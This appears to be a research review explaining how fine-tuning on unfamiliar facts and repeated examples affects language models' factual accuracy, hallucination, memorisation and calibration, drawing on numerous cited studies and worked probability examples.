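K is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer in training, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same ratio for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts that make up 10% of the training set is therefore associated with a drop in accuracy of about 0.8 percentage points. The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy across runs. A similar formula, with smaller effects, also fit accuracy on kinds of fact that were absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located could lead to more wrong answers about who founded a company.

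Training facts can make a model less accurate even when they aren't entirely new to it. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, compared training on well-known and little-known facts. In one experiment, both training sets contained the same kinds of question with the same three answers ("USA", "soccer" and "actor"), but one set covered popular subjects and the other obscure ones. On test questions with other answers, the model trained on popular subjects scored 44.5% and the model trained on obscure ones scored 37.4%.

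They also found that training on more popular facts helped most on test questions about less popular ones. A model that will face obscure questions therefore doesn't need to be trained on obscure facts, and training on them can make its results worse.

The same problem appears in multiple-choice questions. Ren and colleagues found that base models scored 11 to 15 percentage points higher on average when trained on questions they could already answer than when trained on questions they couldn't. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap. When they kept the questions the same but replaced the correct answers with the model's own wrong ones, accuracy on new questions was 5 to 10 points higher. In another test, they kept the correct answers but added the necessary facts to each question so that the model didn't have to memorise them, and average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 42.8%.

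### How learning new facts damages old ones

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on little-known facts teaches a model to take shortcuts. When a model is asked for a person's occupation, it can use what it has stored about that person or just name a common occupation, such as actor. If it has stored little about the person, training strengthens its tendency to name a common occupation.

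They trace this to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token affects the current one. In a simplified one-layer model, they prove that training on a weakly stored fact can shift attention from the subject's name to the words that identify the type of question. The shift affects every question of that type, so the model may stop using facts that are still stored in its weights. Training on well-known facts shifts attention back towards the name.

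Dang, Hu and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (November 2025). They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a Qwen2.5 1.5B base model about 2,000 of them through further pretraining, then used half of those for fine-tuning and half for testing. The model did not see the remaining 1,000 until fine-tuning.

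Replacing all the known facts of one type, such as fields of study, with unknown ones cut test accuracy on that type by more than half. It also lowered accuracy on the other types and on real questions from Wikidata. The damage depended heavily on whether any known facts of the affected type remained. Without them, even a few unknown facts did severe harm, so the overall share of unknown facts is a poor guide to the risk.

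Models that learned more unknown facts also paid less attention to people's names. To check whether this caused the errors, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it was before fine-tuning. Accuracy then fell much less on the affected type and on the Wikidata questions. Adding known facts at the end of training raised attention to names again and repaired much of the damage. This worked better than mixing the same facts in throughout training.

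Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026). They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when they left the Unknown facts out of training.

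They considered three possible causes. The model might learn a general habit of answering without knowledge, it might run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with similar stored ones. To compare these, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, but with a million new facts, its accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points for city-like names and by no more than 4 points for codes.

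With 10,000 new facts, they also tried names that mixed city-like parts with code. The damage grew with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the new names and of real cities, which they measured before fine-tuning:

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
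| City-like, one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Limited capacity doesn't easily explain this result, because storing a million facts about codes takes capacity too. The result is also evidence against a general habit of guessing. The model may still learn to guess only when a name looks like the unfamiliar names in its training data, much as Kang and colleagues propose.

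Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simple model of memory. The model stores each fact as a link between a subject and an answer, and a training step on a new fact also changes the scores of answers for other subjects:

change in an answer's score for a stored subject = learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two subjects

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. If "Greece" then scores higher than "Italy", the model forgets that Milan is in Italy. This is a version of the spillover between questions that Ren and Sutherland describe, where the overlap between the names' representations plays the role of their similarity factor K. On this account, a fact should be harder to forget when the right answer scores further above the highest-scoring wrong answer.

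Weakened attention and interference could both contribute to the damage. Dang and colleagues also found that the damage spread through similarity, in this case between the wordings of questions. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on test questions that were worded like the training questions but had a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on questions that had the same meaning but different wording. This is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' result, since their city-like names share pieces of text with real ones.

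Kaplan and colleagues froze the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The model forgot just as much as in ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the damage doesn't require changes to the attention weights. The model may still have paid less attention to names, because attention also depends on the feed-forward layers' output.

### Do the findings conflict?

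Wang and colleagues found that unknown facts help calibration, and Gekhman and colleagues found that they increase hallucination. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Gekhman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Choose one of four options | Write the answer |
| Starting model | Instruct version of Llama 3 8B | Base version of PaLM 2 |
| Known facts | HighlyKnown only | All three known categories |
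| Main measure | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Accuracy |
| Point in training | Up to 600 steps | Best epoch (5 to 10) and 50 epochs |
| Effect of unknown facts | Better calibration | Little harm at the best epoch, much more after 50 epochs |

Because a model can hallucinate more while becoming less overconfident, unknown facts could improve calibration and increase hallucination in the same model.

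The task doesn't fully explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues also found better calibration when the model had to write answers to medical questions. The length of training probably matters more. At their listed batch size of two, 600 steps cover 1,200 training examples. Gekhman and colleagues' model processed about 30,000 to 60,000 examples before its best epoch and about 300,000 over 50 epochs. These totals come from different models and training settings, but they suggest that Wang and colleagues measured calibration well before unknown facts do the most harm.

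Calibration can change a lot between those stages. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that models were better calibrated early in training, on both image classification and multiple-choice questions. Later training added little accuracy but substantially increased calibration error. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that the best confidence score may depend on the number of epochs.

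Unknown facts may therefore help only temporarily, because training on them starts to raise the model's confidence once it has memorised them. The confident mistakes about new people in Zucchet and colleagues' biography experiment fit this pattern.

Gekhman and colleagues found that their model's accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell to 55.8% after 50 epochs of training on unknown facts. If its confidence had stayed at 95%, it would have been overconfident by about 39 percentage points. They did not report its confidence, so we don't know whether this happened. Measuring calibration throughout a long training run on unknown facts would show whether the benefit disappears.

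The studies disagree about accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they removed questions the model already knew from the training data. Ghosal and colleagues found nearly the opposite on MMLU history questions, where a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half of the data, 58.8% after training on all of it and 55.6% after training on the less familiar half. They tuned early stopping for each training set, so overtraining is unlikely to explain the result. Ren and colleagues also found a clear advantage for known questions after only three epochs.

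One possible reason is that the studies started with different kinds of model. Ghosal and colleagues and Ren and colleagues used base models, which still had to learn to answer questions in the required format. Training on known facts let these models practise the format without learning anything else. Wang and colleagues used instruct models, which could already answer in the required format and so had less to learn from known questions. None of the three studies tested this explanation.

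Training on MaybeKnown facts might offer a compromise between accuracy and calibration. These facts gave Gekhman and colleagues' model its highest accuracy, and 50 epochs of training on them did little damage. The model doesn't always answer them correctly before fine-tuning, so they should also raise its confidence less than HighlyKnown facts do. Wang and colleagues left MaybeKnown facts out of their mixtures, so their experiment doesn't show whether training on them would improve calibration.

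## How does repetition turn training examples into memorised answers?

Each time a model trains on an example, it gives that example a higher probability. Part of the gain fades while the model trains on other data, but if the example is repeated soon enough, the gains add up until the model can reproduce it word for word. In fine-tuning, this can take only a few epochs, and the model's confidence on new questions may rise at the same time.

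### How the gains add up

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this process at each training step. They resumed pretraining OLMo, an open model, and added passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. In one version, they trained the model on the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart.

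The log-probability of the invented facts jumped after each exposure, then fell until the next one. Forgetting was fast at first, then slowed. The model lost about as much of its gain between 10 and 100 steps after the peak as it did between 100 and 1,000 steps after it.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1%. Each exposure adds 1 to the log-probability, and half of that gain fades before the next exposure. The log-probability has to rise from −4.6 to −0.7 for the answer to reach 50%, so the model needs eight exposures to stay above that level. Without fading, it would need four. If the exposures are so far apart that the whole gain fades each time, the model never learns the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models learn popular facts and miss obscure ones.

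Some passages also need more repetition than others to stay memorised. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues studied passages that the open Pythia models had memorised during pretraining (*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, 2026). When a memorised passage occurred more than five times in the training data, updates from other data tended to weaken the model's memory of it, so the model needed the repeats to keep it. Those updates had little such effect on passages memorised from five or fewer occurrences. This suggests that the number of copies a model needs depends on what else it is learning, though the evidence comes from 32 passages of each type and from simulated training steps.

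### Copies, model size and extraction

Researchers usually measure word-for-word memorisation by extraction. They give the model the start of a training passage and check whether greedy decoding produces the rest exactly. The best-known early measurements are in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on continuations of 50 tokens.

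Each time the number of copies of a passage in the training data doubled, the share of passages that Carlini and colleagues could extract rose by roughly the same number of percentage points. A model ten times larger memorised 19 percentage points more of the passages. Longer prompts also helped, with the largest model completing 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450. Good guessing explains little of this, because a GPT-2 model trained on different data completed about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Carlini and colleagues chose many heavily repeated passages, so these percentages are much higher than they would be for typical training text.

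Newer measurements mostly confirm the trend and add some conditions. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) also found that memorisation rises logarithmically with the number of copies and with model size. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), models with ordinary left-to-right training recited little of a passage until it had appeared a fair number of times, and each extra copy after that increased recitation by less.

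*Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation, shows that it also depends on how much other data a model is trained on and when the repeated passages appear. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion. Models forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and memorised more when the passages appeared only in the last quarter. Fine-tuning datasets are small and come at the very end of training, and both conditions favour memorisation.

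Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, controlled the number of copies during fine-tuning itself. They hid email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, then prompted the model with the text that came before each one. In one experiment they used the same 50 items at every level of repetition, so differences between items can't explain the result. The model was Gemma 2 2B, which they trained with LoRA for three epochs:

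| Copies in the training set | Exposures over three epochs | Items recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 15 | 36% |
| 10 | 30 | 90% |
| 20 | 60 | 95% |
| 50 | 150 | 98% |

Most of the change happens between five and ten copies, which is much more abrupt than the trend in GPT-Neo. One likely reason is that the items are short and similar, so the model learns most of them at about the same point. Carlini and colleagues averaged over many kinds of text. Exact recall also tends to appear suddenly because every token must be right. If a model gets each token right 95% of the time, independently, it completes 8% of 50-token passages, but at 99% it completes 61%.

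The number of copies needed for a model to memorise a training example varies between models. When each item appeared ten times in the training data, Noor and colleagues recovered 64% of items from Llama 3.2 1B and almost none from Gemma 3 1B, although the two models are about the same size.

These results are the main argument for deduplication, which means removing repeated text before training. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites earlier research in which models trained on the original data produced about ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. Deduplication doesn't eliminate memorisation, because Carlini and colleagues could still extract some passages that had only a few copies in the training data. Partial repeats matter too. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared training passages that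 a model had learned in similar ways and found that the memorised ones shared many more eight-token phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. Removing only whole duplicates would leave those phrases in place.

### How quickly it happens in fine-tuning

Memorisation during fine-tuning can sometimes be seen in the training loss. *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023), a fast.ai post, describes training a model on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs. The loss changed little within the later epochs but dropped sharply at the start of each one, from 0.8 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to under 0.2. If these are average cross-entropy losses, the typical probability of the right answer rose from 45% to 61% and then to more than 82%.

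They first suspected a bug, but other developers had seen the same steps with different code. Memorisation would explain the steps, because the model has trained on every example one more time by the start of each new epoch.

A second experiment gave stronger evidence of memorisation. Howard and Whitaker raised and then lowered the learning rate within each of two epochs, with the examples in the same order both times. In the second epoch, the training loss fell sharply on examples that the model had first seen at a high learning rate, and rose on those it had first seen at a low one. If the model had simply been getting better at science questions, its loss should not have depended on when it first saw each example.

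The loss on held-out questions got worse as the model became very confident about its training examples, then recovered as its confidence fell. In a later three-epoch run, the held-out loss jumped in the last epoch while accuracy kept improving. Howard and Whitaker attribute that jump to overconfidence, which they consider acceptable when only the ranking of answers matters. They inferred the overconfidence from the loss curves and did not measure calibration.

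In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) measured how often fine-tuned models could complete 20 tokens of a training example exactly. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before the models reached their best task scores or lowest validation perplexity.

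Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, or equivalently 1 divided by the typical token probability. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 50%, and a perplexity of 10 to 10%. Validation perplexity is perplexity on held-out examples. By the time it begins to rise, a model may have memorised a good part of its training set:

| Model | Training examples memorised |
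|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0% |
| Pythia 12B | 21.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% |

Slack and Al Moubayed found that short overlaps predicted memorisation better. One epoch before a model memorised an example, its output already shared many phrases of four to six tokens with that example. Stopping training when this overlap reached a threshold cut memorisation in Pythia 2.8B from 12.2% to 5.5%, but left task performance 7.4% below its best level.

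Validation perplexity can fall while memorisation rises, because the model is also learning things that help on new examples. A model can reproduce some of its training answers and still have reasonable confidence on other questions, at least for a while. Stopping when validation loss is lowest can therefore protect calibration without preventing memorisation.

### When accuracy holds but perplexity climbs

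Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, studied what happens when training continues past that point. They define "over-memorization" as a stage at which a model has excessively memorised its training data and has high test perplexity, but still has good test accuracy. In ordinary overfitting, test accuracy would fall too.

Their main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions. Higher learning rates brought on the stage sooner:

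- At 0.000002, the model still got less than 70% of its training problems right after ten epochs, and showed no sign of over-memorisation.
- At 0.00002, test perplexity was still fairly low after ten epochs. In a run of 20 epochs it reached 16, which means a typical token probability of about 6%, while accuracy stayed above 70%.
- At 0.0002 and 0.0005, test perplexity fell at first and then climbed within ten epochs, while accuracy stayed stable.

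Full fine-tuning was more prone to the problem than LoRA, with test perplexity rising from about the third epoch. The pattern appeared with training sets of 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples, and larger Qwen2.5 models showed it more strongly than smaller ones.

Ruan and colleagues then compared two checkpoints from the run at 0.0002. They call the model after three epochs normal and the model after ten epochs over-memorised. Its perplexity on GSM8K, the school maths test, was about 4.5 times as high, but its accuracy was slightly better:

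| Measure | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| ECE | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Average accuracy on six less familiar tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| GSM8K accuracy with a harmless opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Variety of wording (higher is more varied) | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| AUROC for detecting training examples from their loss | 0.585 | 0.722 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) calculation used the average probability of the tokens in a sampled solution as the measure of confidence. Most of the over-memorised model's answers had a confidence above 0.9. A model with 96% confidence and 76% accuracy, for example, would have an ECE of 0.20. Anyone choosing a checkpoint by GSM8K accuracy would have picked the over-memorised model.

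ECE was already 0.145 after three epochs, so the next seven added less than a third of the final error, and the comparison includes no figure for the base model. Average token probability is also a rough guide to confidence in a maths answer, because most tokens in a solution are routine words and arithmetic. The result fits the other evidence that long training increases overconfidence, but it comes from one pair of checkpoints.

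The loss of accuracy on less familiar tests is also less clear than the average suggests. Nearly half of the drop comes from one set of multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so both models probably had trouble with the answer format. Without that test, average accuracy falls by 1.2 points instead of 2.1. The drop in variety is better supported, since Ruan and colleagues also found it in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

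Accuracy can hold steady while perplexity rises because perplexity measures the probability of one reference solution, and most maths problems have several valid ones. As the model's outputs become less varied, the reference solution can become less likely even when the solution the model generates is right. High test perplexity is therefore partly a sign of lost variety and doesn't prove that the model is overconfident about its final answers.

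The same thing happened in programming. Over ten epochs, perplexity on the HumanEval coding test rose from 1.66 to 4.08 while accuracy rose from 38% to 51%. Ruan and colleagues also report stable accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but the final accuracy was 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Training for many epochs can give the best accuracy. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating a smaller set of long worked solutions substantially improved results on other problems. The gains stopped once the model could predict almost every token of its training solutions. The most accurate model may therefore be one that has nearly memorised its training set, which makes it more important to check its calibration separately from its accuracy.

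### Repeating a sentence or restating a fact

A model can memorise a sentence word for word and still be unable to use the fact in it. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) distinguish verbatim memorisation, the ability to reproduce the exact text, from factual memorisation, the ability to answer questions about its content.

One experiment trained models on descriptions of invented events. Each event appeared in a terse fact sheet and in a set of documents in different styles, such as news articles and blog posts. Models memorised the fact sheets fastest, but training on them produced the smallest improvement on questions about the events. Training on the varied documents produced the largest. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models also saw each fact sheet more often, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of style from that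 of repetition. The models also improved on questions about events missing from their training data, so some of the gain came from learning what the invented material was generally like.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with variety more directly in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught Qwen3 models invented facts, for example that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One method repeated the same statement in two formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

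One test question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under lenient marking, a model could get credit just for stating the fact, while strict marking required the right conclusion. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones after training on the repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. Repeating the statement for longer didn't reliably help. Varying the wording reduced the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4 even without examples that worked through the fact's consequences, so the benefit didn't depend on showing the model how to apply the fact.

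The difference grew when the model learned twenty facts in turn. At the end, it answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if all the training had used repeated statements, and 46% if it had used varied examples. To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, and changed the method for each stage separately. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact:

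| Training for the ten later facts | First fact taught by repetition | First fact taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the first fact made almost no difference. Repetition was harmful because it made the model worse at using facts it had already learned.

Even when the model failed every question about a repeated fact, the original memorised statement typically still kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. A high probability for a sentence is therefore poor evidence that the model can answer questions about it.

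How much variety helps depends on the kind of variety and the training setup. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, cite an earlier experiment in which paraphrasing raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the gains from paraphrases were smaller at first than those from exact copies but faded more slowly, and the two ended up about level. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing helps less when each training step covers more text, which may explain why the results differ.

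Their own experiment used 36 research papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. They continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on different versions of this material, with the same number of tokens each time, and tested it on multiple-choice questions:

| Training text | Questions about stated facts | Questions needing inference |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
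| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The explanations were blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages on the same subject. Training only on these explanations gave the best answers, but the model then assigned a lower probability to the original wording than it did after repetition. Paraphrases barely helped in this setting.

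Varied wording doesn't prevent overconfidence either, as Zucchet and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies showed.

### What repetition improves

Repetition improves recall of the repeated item, as it did with the hidden addresses and phone numbers. When the text is accurate and users will ask for exactly what it contains, such as a product code or an opening time, better recall makes the model's answers more accurate, and high confidence in them is justified.

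Frequent repetition in pretraining data also helps models learn a fact. It usually comes with variety, because a well-known fact appears in many different texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite research showing that the more often two named things, such as a person and a place, appear together in the training data, the better models get at connecting them.

Repeating facts in training improves a model's answers only to questions about those facts or questions that depend on them. Recall improves in the same way when the repeated text is false.

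## Does repeating a fact make it any more likely to be true?

Repeating a fact from the same source doesn't make it more likely to be true, though it can make a model's answer more likely to be right because the model recalls the fact more reliably. Somers and Kim (2025) write in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification* that current fine-tuning methods lack control over a model's confidence partly because they ignore that repeated exposure to a fact "does not make it more correct". Somers and Kim propose updating the weights only when the model doesn't know an answer well enough.

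Spelled out, their argument has three premises:

1. A copy of a training example carries no evidence that the original didn't already carry.
2. Standard fine-tuning raises the model's confidence in the answer each time the example appears.
3. Confidence should rise only when there is new evidence.

If all three claims are true, part of a fine-tuned model's confidence is unjustified. The claim about fine-tuning follows from the gradient of cross-entropy, which keeps raising the probability of the training answer until it reaches 1. The claims about evidence need more argument.

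### What a copied report is worth

Suppose we think a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and then we read it in a source that is right nine times in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how much more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

The odds start at 1 to 1 and the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%.

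Now suppose someone gives us four photocopies of the report. They would contain the claim whether or not it was true, so each has a ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. If four more sources had instead each checked the claim independently, each would multiply the odds by 9, giving 59,049 to 1.

| Reports that agree | Probability if the extra reports are copies | Probability if all are independent |
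|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 99.998% |

Measured by cross-entropy loss, treating five copies of a report as independent is worse than ignoring the report. Suppose that counting the copies this way led us to give 99.998% to many claims from this source, and 90% of them were true. Our average loss would be 1.10. It would be 0.33 if we gave the claims 90%, and 0.69 if we ignored the source and stayed at 50%.

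Many reports fall somewhere between copies and independent checks. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali cite a formula for such cases in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). If the sources' errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ, k sources are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7, and five with a correlation of 1 are worth one.

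### How training counts copies

Bayes' rule and gradient descent treat a copy differently, and Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, gives a way to describe the difference. Richardson separates the probability of a claim from the trust a learner places in a new observation, which sets how far the observation changes the learner's beliefs. (Richardson calls this trust "confidence", but here that word means the probability a model gives its answer.)

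Conditioning, the standard way to update probabilities after an event, is an update with full trust. It gives the event a probability of 1, so conditioning on the same event again changes nothing. In the photocopy example, conditioning on the fact that the source made its report raises the claim's probability to 90%, and repeating the update leaves it at 90%.

An update with partial trust moves a claim's probability only part of the way to certainty. With a trust of 0.5, a claim at 50% moves halfway, to 75%. Applying the same update again moves it to 87.5%, and after five updates it reaches 98.4%. Two updates with a trust of 0.5 have the same effect as one with a trust of 0.75.

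A gradient step resembles a partial update. One step raises the probability of the training answer, though not necessarily to a high value, and enough steps on the same example can bring it close to 1. The number of steps therefore acts as a measure of trust in the example. Most datasets don't record how reliable each example is, so the number of copies determines that trust, whether or not the developer intended it. Richardson gives this as a reason removing duplicates can help.

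Richardson's rules let trust add up only over independent observations, because a learner should take in information only to the extent that it is new. Gradient descent has no such restriction. Its steps shrink as the model gives the training answer a higher probability, but this happens whether or not the example is a copy.

Some repetition can still help. Richardson points out that neural networks benefit from training on the same data many times, since each step takes in only part of the information. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the model's confidence in the training answer rose from 50% to 90% in nine steps and reached 99% after about a hundred. If the answer came from a source that is right nine times in ten, the first nine steps brought the model to the right level of confidence, and the later steps made it overconfident.

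Somers and Kim's conclusion is therefore too broad if it means that every increase in confidence after the first copy is unwarranted, because a single training step may leave the model less confident than the evidence justifies. But when the dataset gives only one answer, training with cross-entropy keeps pushing confidence above 90%, even if the evidence justifies only 90%.

### Repetition in natural text

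Repetition can be good evidence when the reports come from different people. If a thousand authors have each checked a fact, and a model becomes more confident in it after training on all their texts, that added confidence is based on evidence.

The number of reports doesn't show how many are independent. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, describes three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One has read its audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and a third has interviewed its suppliers, so their agreement is strong evidence. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different arguments, but all relied on one credit-rating report. Bara proves that no method that uses only the reports can always tell such cases apart, because both can produce the same reports.

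The next-token loss is also computed from the text alone, so it has the same limitation. A thousand websites that copied a claim from one mistaken article can raise the probability a model assigns to that claim as much as a thousand websites that checked it.

Bara also measured how much overconfidence double counting can cause, using more than 20,000 calls to a language model. The model read invented documents and reported what they showed, and a formula combined the reports as if they were independent. The resulting uncertainty ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence. The problem disappeared when the reports came from 16 separate pieces of evidence. The experiment did not test how training changes a model's weights.

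Repeated readings of the same evidence also tended to contain the same mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.72 between their errors. Developers who use a language model to reword training facts face a similar risk. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied wording helps a model use a fact, but two dozen rewordings of one statement still have one source, and they may share any error that the rewriting model introduced.

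Some of the confidence a model gains in pretraining is justified because independent sources report the same fact. Extra epochs of fine-tuning repeat the same examples, so they don't justify more confidence in this way.

### Better recall can justify more confidence

How often a model's answers are right depends on whether it can recall a fact as well as on whether the fact is true.

Suppose a source is right 90% of the time. A model recalls the source's answer with probability r, and guesses with 10% accuracy when it can't. Its accuracy is then:

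accuracy = 0.9 × r + 0.1 × (1 − r)

If repetition raises recall from 20% to 100%, accuracy rises from 26% to 90%, and the model's confidence should rise with it. The facts are no more likely to be true. Once recall is complete, more copies can't raise accuracy above 90%, but they can still raise confidence.

So Somers and Kim are right that repeating a fact doesn't make it more likely to be true, but this alone doesn't show that a model's confidence in its answers is too high. Their argument applies once recall has stopped improving. This fits Wang and colleagues' training run on known questions, where confidence kept rising after accuracy had levelled off.

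The number of repeats doesn't perfectly predict recall either. *LMEnt* (2025), which introduces a set of models and data for tracing what models learn in pretraining, tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. The model recalled frequent facts better overall. But between one test and the next, it forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in that interval and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

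Better recall also makes a model repeat false statements more often. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), models trained on false social media posts about fires claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arrests for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral posts and 3 of 36 after training on corrected ones. The count for the false posts ranged from 2 of 12 answers in one training run to 8 of 12 in another.

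### Confidence that spreads to other questions

High confidence in a training answer can be justified. If experts have checked an exam key and 99% of its answers are right, a model should be 99% confident when someone asks it one of those questions again, however many epochs it needed to learn them. The key's accuracy justifies that confidence, and repetition only helps the model learn the answers.

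If 10% of the training answers are wrong and the model memorises them all with 99% confidence, it is overconfident by nine percentage points even on the training questions.

Researchers usually measure calibration on new questions, though, and copies of a training example provide no information about those. The argument can explain overconfidence on new questions only if repeated training raises confidence on them by more than it raises accuracy.

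The spillover between similar questions is good evidence that this can happen, as are the confident mistakes about new people in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment. But the extra premise doesn't always hold. Repeating long worked solutions also made models better at other problems, which could justify more confidence.

With this premise, the argument no longer depends on doubts about the training facts. Even if every answer in a fine-tuning set were certainly true, repeating those answers could still make the model overconfident about everything else.

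### What models learn from conflicting claims

Training data often contain both a true claim and a false one about the same subject. If training rewarded only repetition, the model would tend to produce the more common claim. If training favoured truth, the model would produce the correct claim more often than that claim's frequency alone would predict.

Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. The errors all followed one consistent false rule in some training sets and were random in others.

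Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one can give a misleading result. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and the model can't predict which of ten errors will appear in the other half. If it only matches these frequencies, it gives the correct solution 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution beats every individual error but still has only half the probability. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that could have appeared. The results for models with 86 million parameters were:

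| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Correct solution's share if only frequency mattered | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| One, following a consistent false rule | 50% | 48.8% |
| One random error | 50% | 56.3% |
| Two random errors | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Four random errors | 20% | 36.1% |

On a stricter selection of problems, the share with one random error was 59.0%. With the consistent rule, the share fell slightly short, mostly because that rule's solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable. When Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3%.

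So models somewhat favored the correct answer over random errors, but not over a consistent false rule. Between the correct rule and the false one, they favored whichever was more frequent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

This partly supports the idea that training can benefit from independent sources. People often give different wrong answers when they make mistakes separately, but the same wrong answer when they copy a mistake. Training seems to penalise scattered errors, but the benefit is modest. In Krestnikov's main tests, the smallest models showed no benefit, and a false rule of a different kind also did worse, for unclear reasons.

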